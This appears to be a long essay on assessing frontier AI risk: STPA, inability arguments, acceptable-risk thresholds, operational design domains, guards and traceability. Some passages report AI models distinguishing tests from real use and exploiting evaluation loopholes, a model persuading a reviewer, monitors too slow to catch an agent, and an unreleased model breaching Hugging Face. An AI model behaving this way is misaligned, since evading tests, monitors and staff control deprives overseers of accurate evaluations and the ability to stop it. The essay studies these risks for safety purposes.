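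Mylius applied STPA to a safety case sketch that other researchers had written for the same scenario and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Some were technical, such as a buggy safeguard with no check on whether it had worked. Others were human or organisational. The model might persuade a reviewer to make a wrong judgement, or security staff might lack the authority to shut the model down when research managers wanted to finish a project.

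This is weaker evidence for STPA than it first appears, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and almost any second look would have added something. Mylius himself says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Nobody has yet given the same AI system to two teams, one with STPA and one without, and compared what they found. His best evidence on the effort STPA takes and the benefit it brings comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the service was ordinary software, and the estimate was made in hindsight.

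Carlucci and colleagues took the idea further in June 2026 by modelling an imaginary frontier developer that uses a coding agent internally. They based the model on what real developers and legislators had published. They asked how staff could become unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Besides STPA, they used two related methods, one for finding gaps in a written plan and one for studying how everyday work drifts from it.

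Carlucci and colleagues identified about 50 gaps. Developers had published a good deal about technical controls, such as monitoring and restrictions on what an agent may access. The open questions about these controls were mostly whether they were strong enough, for example whether a monitor that reports after 30 minutes can catch an agent that acts much faster. Developers had published far less about who runs the controls. Carlucci and colleagues found that someone had the authority to widen the agent's use, but they could not find a named person or body with the power to pause or restrict it, or one responsible for reporting incidents.

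These gaps are in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have filled them privately. Their imaginary developer is also a composite, so its gaps may not all apply to a given company. For example, they list catastrophic risk assessment among the tasks that nobody is named to perform, but Anthropic's current policy names the executives who decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. The researchers add that other analysts might draw the diagram differently and find other hazards.

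One of the hazards they did find, a mismatch between a company's safeguards and what its model can do, shows why a developer needs both methods. An engineer can work out from a diagram that such a mismatch would be dangerous, but has to evaluate the model's capabilities to know whether there is one. Mylius likewise wants STPA to complement capability thresholds. Analysts can use STPA to decide which abilities matter and where to set a threshold, and evaluation results then help them correct their understanding of the system.

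### The inability argument

Developers have a good reply to the charge that they test capabilities when they should be analysing hazards. If a harm can happen only with the help of an ability that the model lacks, then showing that the model lacks it is enough to deal with that harm. Frontier AI safety researchers call this an inability argument. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written a template for one about cyberattacks, and Feakins and colleagues complain that a central claim in it rests directly on test results. The steps between the results and the claim would be roughly these:

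1. The harm can come about in this way only if the model supplies a certain ability.
2. Testers would have found the ability if the model had it.
3. They looked for it and did not find it.
4. In use, the model will have no more tools, access or training than it had in the tests.
5. Therefore the model will not cause the harm in this way.

An inability argument, which holds that a model isn't capable of causing a given harm, is especially useful for general-purpose models because it covers every use at once, including those nobody has thought of. Analyzing the hazards of each use separately would be impossible to finish, since nobody can list all the uses. The argument also resembles the first step in safety engineering, which is to remove hazards where possible. For example, a plant that holds no chlorine doesn't need an analysis of chlorine leaks.

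Khlaaf has used an inability argument herself. The 1E rating in the Codex analysis rested on the claim that malicious people would not build a weapons system with Codex, because it could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. The critics therefore cannot reject this kind of reasoning altogether, and can only object that developers rely on it too much or for the wrong harms.

How much the argument proves depends mainly on the second step. Suppose that before the tests, experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The tests would reveal it 90% of the time if it were there, and they never raise a false alarm. The model fails every task. The chance that it has the ability anyway is

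(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

or about 2.4%. The harm requires the ability, so the chance of the harm coming about in this way can't be higher than 2.4%, even if nobody knows what people would do with the model. But if the testers are less skilled and would find the ability only half the time, the figure rises to 11%.

Testers may well miss an ability that a model has, a problem that AI researchers call under-elicitation. Khlaaf and colleagues noticed in 2022 that a single word in a request often decided whether Codex got the answer right, so a failure might be due to the wording of the task. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently in tests, the second step becomes less reliable, and adding more tasks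 will not fix it.

The inability argument is therefore strongest when a model falls far short of the ability being tested. Codex lost track of four variables, so there was no reason to worry that it could design a missile. For a model just below a threshold, the experts' starting estimate is higher, and a small improvement in the testers' technique could change the result. Even 2.4% would be high for a harm that could kill thousands.

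The fourth step fails when someone changes the system around the model. A model that can only suggest code to a programmer may be unable to damage a network, but the same model might be able to if it had passwords and an internet connection. OpenAI itself describes what its Astra model can do with suitable tools and access. A developer can partly address this by testing the model with the best tools available and repeating the tests after each change. Khlaaf and colleagues rightly gave continuous evaluation as the way to verify the controls on their 1E hazard, because their rating depended on Codex being able to do only narrow tasks, which could not be assumed of its successors. But once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot control which tools people add.

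For many harms the argument fails because its first step is false. The wrong dose in the hospital did not require any dangerous capability. Codex tended to add bugs to code that already had some because of a weakness in the model, which a test for dangerous capabilities would not have caught. A better model will not necessarily make such harms rarer. It will make fewer mistakes, but people may also check its work less. The Codex team had already listed this hazard in 2022, calling it "falling asleep at the wheel".

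A developer could answer that its framework was never meant to cover such harms. Mylius describes the frameworks as tripwires for a few threats with very high potential damage, and it is reasonable to look hardest for those. This defence works as long as people use the results only to judge those threats. A low score on a hacking test is good evidence about hacking, but it becomes misleading when a hospital or a defence ministry takes it as evidence that the model is safe for its own purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West chiefly object to this use of capability evaluations.

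### Whether capability risks are speculative

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West further argued that the capabilities in these frameworks were speculative and unverifiable, and therefore unsuitable for safety frameworks. They also said that worries about misuse were not new, since people had long worried about nuclear proliferation and about criminals using software.

The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks is no longer speculative. OpenAI assigned Astra's Critical rating itself, and a company may benefit if its product seems powerful. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the severity of the 81 flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in the browser with GPT-6 Cyber, and the breach at Hugging Face affected a real company. Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyber operations, though their evidence came largely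 from AI companies.

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. This is different from observing that ability. The developers could not complete an inability argument, so they treated the ability as possible. "Speculative" describes this risk better than it describes cyberattacks, but a safety engineer who could not exclude a catastrophic hazard would also add protection before anyone had been hurt.

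The critics' other point still holds despite these measurements. Knowing that a model can find flaws in a browser is not enough to predict how often people will come to harm, which also depends on who has the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves. Mozilla can repair the Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers report to it, which makes its users safer. A criminal who found the same 81 flaws with the same model could have tried to use each one to break into people's computers.

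## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect forecast of how many people a model would harm each year, someone would still have to decide how many is too many to release it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over this decision and that it is not theirs to make in a democracy.

### Risk tolerance, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person is willing to bear. A risk threshold, such as the regulator's limit of 0.00002 fatal bursts a year at the chemical plant, converts that tolerance into a level above which someone must act.

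A capability threshold sets the point at which an AI developer adds safeguards, without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a law requires a second wall around any tank that holds more than ten tonnes of chlorine. The operator knows from this when to build a wall, but not how many deaths from chlorine the lawmakers would accept. The lawmakers may have calculated the ten tonnes from a limit on deaths, or they may have picked a round number. Similarly, whether a capability threshold keeps the risk tolerable depends on how the developer chose it.

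### Starr's two scales and his limits for nuclear power

Khlaaf and Myers West's account of who should choose the limit comes from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Kates and Kasperson, in *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)*, date the comparative study of technological risks to a 1969 paper by Starr.

Starr described two ways of adding up harm. On the individual scale, each further day of disability counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. If a person's first day counts as 1 unit, the second as 2 and so on, the year adds up to 66,795 units and the 365 single days to 365. On the societal scale, every day counts the same, so the two cases are equally bad. Starr believed that autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, which serves to preserve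 the regime, while democracies mix the two.

Engineers now use these terms slightly differently. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people.

Starr also held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that letting technical experts decide whether to accept it is a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this argument to AI developers, who both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

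Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. He set the design target far lower, at 10⁻⁸, to leave a margin for error, since engineers could estimate a plant's risk only roughly.

Khlaaf and Myers West quote the lower figure as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but a yearly risk of 10⁻⁸ means 0.01 deaths per million people, and 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷. They copied the figure correctly; the mismatch is already in Starr's abstract. The exponent is probably correct. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a RAND Corporation study for the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, read Starr's goal as 10⁻⁸ and noted that his two limits differed by a factor of 10,000. They thought a gap that wide might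 cancel the benefit of having numbers at all.

Starr wrote these limits for people living near a power station, and they transfer badly to AI. If 50,000 people live near a reactor, his target allows 0.0005 deaths a year, or one every 2,000 years. A general-purpose model might affect all 8 billion people on Earth, in which case the target would allow 80 deaths a year and the upper bound would allow 800,000. A one-in-100-million chance each year of killing everybody would also meet the target exactly, because each person's yearly risk would be 10⁻⁸.

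A limit for frontier AI would therefore also have to cover societal risk in the modern sense, as Buhl and colleagues' illustrative figure does by specifying at least 1,000 deaths. A government that worries especially about mass casualties isn't necessarily protecting itself at the expense of its citizens, which complicates the link that Khlaaf and Myers West draw between societal risk and autocracy.

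### The argument that the decision belongs to the public

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can call a system safe without a threshold for how much risk is too much.
2. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, which technical knowledge alone cannot settle.
3. In a democracy, such judgements belong to the public and to bodies that answer to it.
4. AI developers now choose the thresholds for their own models.
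5. Their frameworks therefore lack legitimacy as well as rigour.

A risk threshold can exist without a stated number. For decades, American regulators licensed nuclear reactors on a finding of "reasonable assurance" that a plant posed no undue risk. They accepted some level of risk but never stated how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI. A developer that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then find it hard to examine the limit or notice when the developer relaxes it. The premise therefore holds in the weaker form that every release implies a threshold, and stating that threshold lets other people check it.

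The claim that thresholds are value judgements has the best support. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 safety criteria proposed for nuclear power over ten years. The proposed limits on how often a reactor core could melt ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.0045 times a year, a factor of 9,000. People sometimes reached the same number for quite different reasons. Criteria that differed by orders of magnitude often had equally plausible justifications, so better physics would not have settled which one to choose.

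The claim that the public has to make the judgement is more contentious. Khlaaf and Myers West support it partly by pointing to history, saying that American safety limits came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts.

### Where the nuclear and aviation limits came from

Khlaaf and Myers West write that the first risk analyses cemented society's accepted thresholds in the context of the Cold War. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its own limits, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), supports this only in part. According to that history, Congress left the phrase "adequate protection" undefined in 1954 and told the regulator to define it. Until 1975, no method existed for quantifying the safety of the most common type of reactor. As late as 1982, Solomon and Nelson found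 little consensus on what the thresholds should be.

The push for numerical goals came after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's expert advisory committee drafted the first set of goals in 1980, doing both the technical work and what the NRC history calls the "predominantly social and political task" of setting the criteria. The nuclear industry's trade body published its own proposal in May 1981. The commission held two workshops that year, in April and July, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a proposal for public comment in February 1982 and adopted a final policy in 1986.

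Under the 1982 proposal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that nearby residents already face from other accidents. If other accidents kill 50 in every 100,000 people a year, a reactor should add no more than one death a year for every 2 million residents. A similar limit covered cancer. The commission's staff were to use these limits as guidelines, not as a substitute for the existing regulations.

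Aviation's best-known limit has even less public debate behind it. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than one in a billion for each hour of flight. European certification guidance explains how engineers arrived at this. Past records showed about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and shared the risk out among them:

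0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

The guidance admits that the hundred was arbitrary. The starting point was simply the accident rate that passengers were already living with.

Starr chose his upper bound in much the same way. In *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on Starr's earlier work, Otway and Cohen (1975) note that analysts can learn what risks a society accepts by surveying people or by studying recorded statistics. Starr used statistics, but people may live with a risk because they have no choice. Kasperson (1983) argues in *Acceptability of human risk* that most technological risks "are not accepted but are imposed", and that disputes over the level of risk are often really about whether the institutions managing it are adequate.

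So experts and companies wrote the first drafts of risk limits in the nuclear industry too. AI lacks the later stage, in which a public body asks for objections, adopts a limit and is accountable for it. Khlaaf and Myers West's history is too flattering to the nuclear industry, but their contrast with AI still holds. Kasperson's view supports it better than their history does, because he thinks a fair process matters more than formal analysis, and that view doesn't depend on nuclear regulators having been fully democratic.

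Starr's position fits awkwardly with theirs in one respect. In 1981 he worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, and he wanted regulation to build on the industry's financial interest in safety. He argued that protecting the investment in a plant often requires more safety than protecting the public does. Under his proposal, the regulator would check that companies practised good engineering and management, and would set requirements for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as remote siting and containment buildings.

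Much of what frontier frameworks cover falls into that last group. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the attack damages the hospital but not the developer's computers. Even by Starr's reasoning, which is rather favorable to industry, government should set the requirements for safeguards against misuse.

### What the frameworks and the law say about acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, in numbers or in words.

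The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI's staff helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria come from. The grades also describe what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Still, the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check against the frameworks, and the gap remains in those in force in 2026. Anthropic's thresholds include no tolerable frequency of harm, and OpenAI's standard is that risks be "sufficiently minimized".

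Several developers also measure their risk against their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If each company accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market poses, the accepted risk nearly doubles after seven such releases.

Developers now make these decisions under some legal constraint. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines give stated commitments more weight, but they may also discourage developers from making precise ones. A company that promises at most one serious incident in 100 years can visibly break that promise, whereas a court would have to define "acceptable" risk before deciding whether a company had exceeded it.

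A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and it must then submit its framework to the EU's AI Office. For each serious risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

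The signatory must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests understated the model's abilities or people find ways around the safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Unlike voluntary frameworks, the Code therefore requires developers to give their reasons to a public authority. But it sets no figure for acceptable harm, and a signatory can define its tiers by capability alone, without estimating risk. Developers still decide first how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can now question their decision. Congress, by contrast, gave a similar judgement to a government agency in 1954.

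### Limits for harms that have never happened

Developers have a practical reason not to state a limit on catastrophic harm, since nobody could tell whether they were meeting it. Buhl and colleagues, for example, give a figure of one event in ten million years. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a system stays below that rate would require about 30 million years of observation without an event.

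Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident without waiting for accidents to happen, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but their estimates have changed considerably. A major American study in 1975 gave a best estimate of 0.00005 core melts per reactor per year. By 1982, Solomon and Nelson were reporting estimates of 0.0004 to 0.0008, which is 8 to 16 times as high. AI developers lack such failure rates and would also have to guess what criminals and hostile governments will try. A precise probability of catastrophe calculated this way could easily give false confidence.

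Some people would instead consider an AI system safe enough if it made no more mistakes on average than the people who now do the job. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Suppose a hospital's nurses and an AI model each misread 1 chart in 1,000. The nurses' mistakes are scattered, and a colleague often catches them, but the model may misread every chart from one ward on the same morning. Equal averages therefore do not show equal risk. The comparison is still useful, since a model that does worse than a nurse is hard to defend, but there is no human average for events such as an engineered pandemic.

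The more common answer is to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, because testers can at least measure what a model does. Similarly, the NRC was unsure how many people a severe accident would kill, so it proposed a separate limit on core melts of one in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. But engineers had published an estimate of how core melts related to deaths. The 1975 study gave a core melt a 2% chance of killing someone quickly, so a reactor at the limit would have a fatal accident of this kind about once in 500,000 years. Solomon and Nelson thought the 2% simplistic, a criticism they could make because the estimate had been published. AI developers have mostly not published corresponding estimates linking a capability to the harm it might lead to.

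Some researchers want developers to base their safety limits on a stated level of acceptable risk. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then models how the harm could occur and uses this to set a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a linked standard for how well the safeguards must work. If the AI model crosses the threshold, the safeguards must meet the standard. If they can't, the developer pauses.

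With invented numbers, suppose the limit is one major power cut caused with a model's help every 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Analysts expect 200 criminal groups a year to try. Without safeguards, each group's chance of success may then be at most

0.01 ÷ 200 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold is the test score at which analysts think the model would raise a group's chance above that. If a new model would give each group a 1% chance, its safeguards may let through only 1 attempt in 200. This is much the same arithmetic as for the valve at the chemical plant.

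The figure of 200 groups is a guess. If the true number is 2,000, the safeguards must let through no more than 1 attempt in 2,000, so the final answer is no more certain than before. But a police force that knows the true number could correct the estimate, and a developer that relaxed its threshold would have to say which number had changed.

The calculation also separates estimating risk from deciding how much is acceptable, as Starr wanted. The developer's staff and outside experts can estimate the number of attackers and their chances of success. The 0.01 is a choice that a parliament or a regulator could make without knowing how the model works. Stelling and colleagues' scheme has the developer choose it, which would address the complaint about rigour but not the one about legitimacy.

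## Assessing a model that has no defined use

The regulator in the chemical plant example set a limit for one vessel, knowing which chemicals it held and who was nearby. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model doesn't know how its customers will use it. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the safety of such a model until someone says what it is for, and she proposes to fix this with a tool from automated driving.

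### Operational design domains for cars and for AI

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's makers designed it to work. The maker of a self-driving car might specify that it drives itself only on motorways, in dry weather and at up to 100 km/h. Its engineers then look for hazards within those limits. They have to consider a lorry that brakes suddenly, but not a child who runs out between parked cars. As Khlaaf points out, a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm.

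Someone also has to enforce the limits. If it starts to rain, the car must detect this and hand over control or stop. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that engineers must show that the detection is accurate enough. (Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at the research institute SRI International. Both have long experience with safety-critical software.)

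Khlaaf's 2023 proposal was to give AI systems of every kind an ODD. Her version has five categories:

- the application, with 17 fields such as health, law and defence
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data trained the model and those who check its output
- the "vector" or attack surface, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the user's screen
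- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
- the organisation's assets, such as money, data and equipment

Assessors first choose an application and decide whether to examine the whole product or part of it. They then go through the other categories and ask what hazards could arise from each combination. Each category becomes a column in the hazard table, beside the trigger, the effect and the rating. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category, even those where they see no risk. She also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because companies often cite one as a safeguard without specifying what that person does.

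The method is laborious. Khlaaf's lists have 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of assets, counting only the main entries, so a single application has 6,384 combinations. Assessors would have to skip most of them, and Khlaaf doesn't explain how to choose which to assess.

Her categories also differ from a car's ODD because most are things to consider and only some can serve as limits. A clinic could limit a skin-cancer classifier to the skin types in its training data, but no developer can confine a chatbot to honest users by writing "honest users" in its ODD.

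### One model in two jobs

Suppose a general-purpose model leaves out an important detail in 1 of every 200 documents it writes. A housing association uses it to draft 2,000 letters a month that tell tenants when a plumber will visit. A hospital uses the same model to summarise 2,000 patient records a month for its surgeons. Each organisation gets about 10 faulty documents a month. Two entries in Khlaaf's format might look like this:

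| | Drafting letters | Summarising patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Housing | Health |
| People involved | A clerk and a tenant | A surgeon and a patient |
| Vector | The text on the clerk's screen | The text on the surgeon's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Language: some tenants can't easily phone to ask | Age: older patients have longer records, with more to leave out |
| Assets | The plumber's time | Medical data |
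| Hazard | A letter omits the time of the visit | A summary omits a blood thinner |
| Trigger | The clerk sends the letter unread | The surgeon operates without stopping the drug |
| Effect | The tenant misses the plumber | The patient bleeds to death |
| Rating | 4A (minor, frequent) | 1C (catastrophic, occasional) |

If 1 in 120 of the hospital's faulty summaries leads to a death, one patient dies each year. On the grid that Khlaaf and her colleagues used for Codex, the housing association may keep using the model after a review, while the hospital must stop using it at once. The model would score 99.5% in both cases on a benchmark of how often its documents were complete.

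Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which means someone has to decide where one use ends and the next begins. If the housing association's clerk starts using the model to draft eviction notices, a family could lose its home because of a notice that omits a deadline. The old assessment doesn't cover that harm, even though the clerk is still drafting letters to tenants.

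### The intractability argument

Khlaaf's argument about general-purpose models runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk depends on use, because the same fault can be harmless in one use and fatal in another.
2. People can use a general-purpose model in more ways than anyone can list.
3. To show that the model is safe in general, an assessor would have to cover the hazards of all those uses.
4. Therefore nobody can show that the model is safe in general.

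She calls the evaluation of such models "intractable due to the sheer number of applications". Trail of Bits, announcing her paper, more cautiously called such evaluation "difficult".

In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a 2023 submission to a US government agency, Khlaaf argued that a claim about an AI system may hold only within a stated scope. She concluded that regulators should mostly handle AI sector by sector, under the rules that already apply in each sector. She opposed a general licence for AI systems, partly because they are defined so broadly that the licence would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

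Khlaaf supports the argument with an analogy from aviation. Before an aircraft design enters service, the regulator issues a type certificate confirming that the specific design meets the airworthiness requirements for aircraft of its kind. No regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for use on roads, at sea and in the air. She thinks it would be just as unproductive to insist on evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

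The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute, but the third is too strong. An assessor doesn't always have to go through the uses one by one. A rope maker who knows that a rope breaks at 1,000 kg can tell every customer so without asking what they will hang from it. The inability argument about cyberattacks covers every use in the same way. The range of uses does rule out a general verdict that the model is "safe", just as the rope maker can't promise that nobody will use the rope dangerously.

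### Parts that engineers assess before they know the product

The car industry has a version of this problem. A company may design a brake sensor before it knows which car will use it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about the car, for example that the brakes can tolerate a false reading for 50 milliseconds. It designs and tests the sensor on that basis and gives the car maker the assumptions along with the part. The car maker then checks whether they hold for its car. If the real brakes tolerate only 20 milliseconds, one of the two companies has to change its design or show that the difference doesn't matter.

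Aviation has a similar arrangement, which weakens Khlaaf's analogy. The American regulation she cites also covers type certificates for engines and propellers, and one type of engine can go into several types of aircraft. The aircraft maker still has to show that the whole aircraft meets the rules with that engine installed. Khlaaf knows this kind of work well. She co-wrote a 2019 report on the use and licensing of off-the-shelf digital devices in safety-critical industries.

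An AI developer could try the same thing. It could assume that customers will give the model typed English records of at most 50 pages and have a pharmacist check every drug name, then publish the omission rate under those conditions. The hospital would check whether its records and staff matched the assumptions.

This would be useful, but a model is harder to assess this way than a sensor. A brake sensor measures pressure about as well in a van as in a sports car, whereas a model's error rate can change with the task. In the example, the rate of 1 in 200 was assumed to be the same for letters and patient records, but a real model might do much worse on medical notes full of abbreviations. The supplier of a sensor also has a specification to test against, while Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI systems often have no explicit functional requirements. A model's developer would have to make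 its assumptions so narrow that they more or less defined a use, which is what Khlaaf asked for.

Bloomfield and Rushby still think that developers must provide some assurance for a general-purpose model apart from any application. One reason is that the model receives requests from many products. Suppose it fails dangerously once in a million requests. A product that sends it 1,000 requests a day will see such a failure about once every three years, but if 1,000 products each send that many, there will be about one failure a day. They suggest that the model should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single product built on it, though they admit that assuring it seems harder.

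### Harms that follow the model from use to use

Some harms don't depend on a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a model's capabilities can also lead to harm, for example when someone uses it to learn how to make a biological weapon. The housing association and the hospital both have a model with that knowledge, whatever they bought it for.

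Even this hazard depends on how people can reach the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical-advice system, which has no need to query its underlying model about chemical weapons. Its builders should prevent it from doing so. Similarly, the hospital's staff can't ask about weapons if they can only press a button marked "Summarise". The hazard remains wherever the developer offers the same model as an open-ended chatbot.

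An ODD based on intended uses is little help with the chatbot, because it leaves out criminal use. Buhl and colleagues tie a safety case to an "operational context", as engineers do, but they define the context mainly by who can use the model and how, so it can cover more than one use. In their illustrative sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected violations of the rules to a member of staff. The safety case includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Once these changes use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

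This satisfies Khlaaf's demand that a claim have a stated scope, without requiring a list of uses. It works because the sketch covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people and relies on an inability argument. A hospital could not use it to judge how the model handles questions about blood thinners. An assessment needs one scope for harms that depend on what the model is used for and another for harms that depend on who has access to it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, likewise limits its central claim to a system "operating within its defined scope".

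### Guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on the model as little as possible. They favour the dependability perspective, in which engineers treat the model as a part that will fail and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that catch its failures. Engineers already do this with off-the-shelf software whose origins they can't check. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers train, adjust and test a model until they are confident in how it will behave.

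At the hospital, the guard could be an ordinary program that takes the list of current drugs from the patient's record and checks that each one appears in the summary. If one is missing, the program blocks the summary and the surgeon reads the full record. Suppose engineers can show that the guard misses at most 1 in 1,000 incomplete summaries. Even if the model left out a drug every time, at most 1 summary in 1,000 would reach a surgeon with a drug missing, so the engineers can claim that rate without relying on the model. If they also rely on the model's omission rate of 1 in 200, they can claim 1 in 200,000, provided that the guard doesn't tend to fail on the same records as the model.

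The guard works only because the drugs are in a list. If a nurse has written "still on his old blood thinner" in the notes, an ordinary program can't interpret it, and a guard that uses AI to read the notes may make the same mistake as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the central difficulty. They compare eight designs for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and only the four with a conventionally engineered backup guard get more than weak assurance. In one of the weaker designs, the guard relies on the same AI-generated picture of the road as the system it guards, so even if engineers proved the guard correct, the car might still hit a cyclist who was missing from that picture.

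Simple guards have the opposite fault. They intervene too often and too crudely, for example by slamming on the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. A guard that uses radar and emergency braking might suit heavy traffic, while one that uses longer-range cameras and slows the car might suit a highway. A separate detector chooses between the guards, and it needs strong assurance of its own.

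All this requires knowing what the model is for. When a user asks a general-purpose model to rewrite an essay, a guard can't distinguish a foreign student who wants help with her English from someone who is plagiarising. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards can't provide assurance for a general-purpose model. Their view of the model itself is therefore close to Khlaaf's, but they give the hospital a way to use the model without first proving it reliable.

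Bloomfield and Rushby put this more sharply in October 2025, calling for engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI", and for regulators to focus on the deployed system and its application. They want developers to provide interfaces that let customers add external checks. They also called the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and said that any threat from AI more intelligent than people was remote. The case for guards doesn't depend on either claim, because a hospital needs the guard as long as nobody can put a reliable limit on the model's failure rate, however intelligent the model is.

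Some practitioners have reached similar views. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (September 2026), an interview study, a telecoms engineer argued that one AI system should not generate both the code and the guardrails that check it, just as developers should not test their own work. Another interviewee's advice was to "box it in and prove it". These are opinions from a small group, and the study did not measure how well boxed-in systems perform.

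Safety assessment that focuses on deployed products can also come too late. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, so no customer had yet chosen an application for it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its analysis of frontier safety frameworks with the question "What is the system?" In this case, the system was the model plus the tools and network connections OpenAI had given it. This was a specific use in a known setting, and OpenAI could have analysed its hazards before switching the system on.

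## Tracing safety claims back to requirements and evidence

Even if OpenAI had analysed the hazards of its unreleased model, someone would still have had to check that each hazard had a safeguard and that each safeguard worked. Engineers make these checks possible through traceability, which means documenting the links between each hazard or requirement and the design, tests and evidence that address it. An assessor can then start from a hazard and find the test that covers it, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there.

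### One thread through aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software usually follow a set of guidelines called DO-178C. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, which deals with the previous version, gives a fire in the cargo hold as an example of a hazard. Designers can add a system that detects and suppresses fires, but then they have to ask how that system might fail. Suppose its software reads two smoke detectors ten times a second. With invented details, the record might look like this:

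| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A fire in the cargo hold burns unnoticed |
| System requirement | The aircraft shall warn the crew within 60 seconds of a fire starting |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall raise the alarm when both detectors report smoke for 3 seconds |
| Low-level software requirement | Count successive readings with smoke on both detectors; raise the alarm at 30; return to 0 after a clear reading |
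| Code | The 12 lines that keep the count |
| Test | Feed in 29 smoky readings, then a 30th |
| Result | No alarm at 29, alarm at 30 |

An assessor can find missing tests by tracing each requirement down to the tests for it. For example, if the software must rely on one of two detectors when the other breaks, and the record lists no test for that requirement, nobody has shown that the software meets it.

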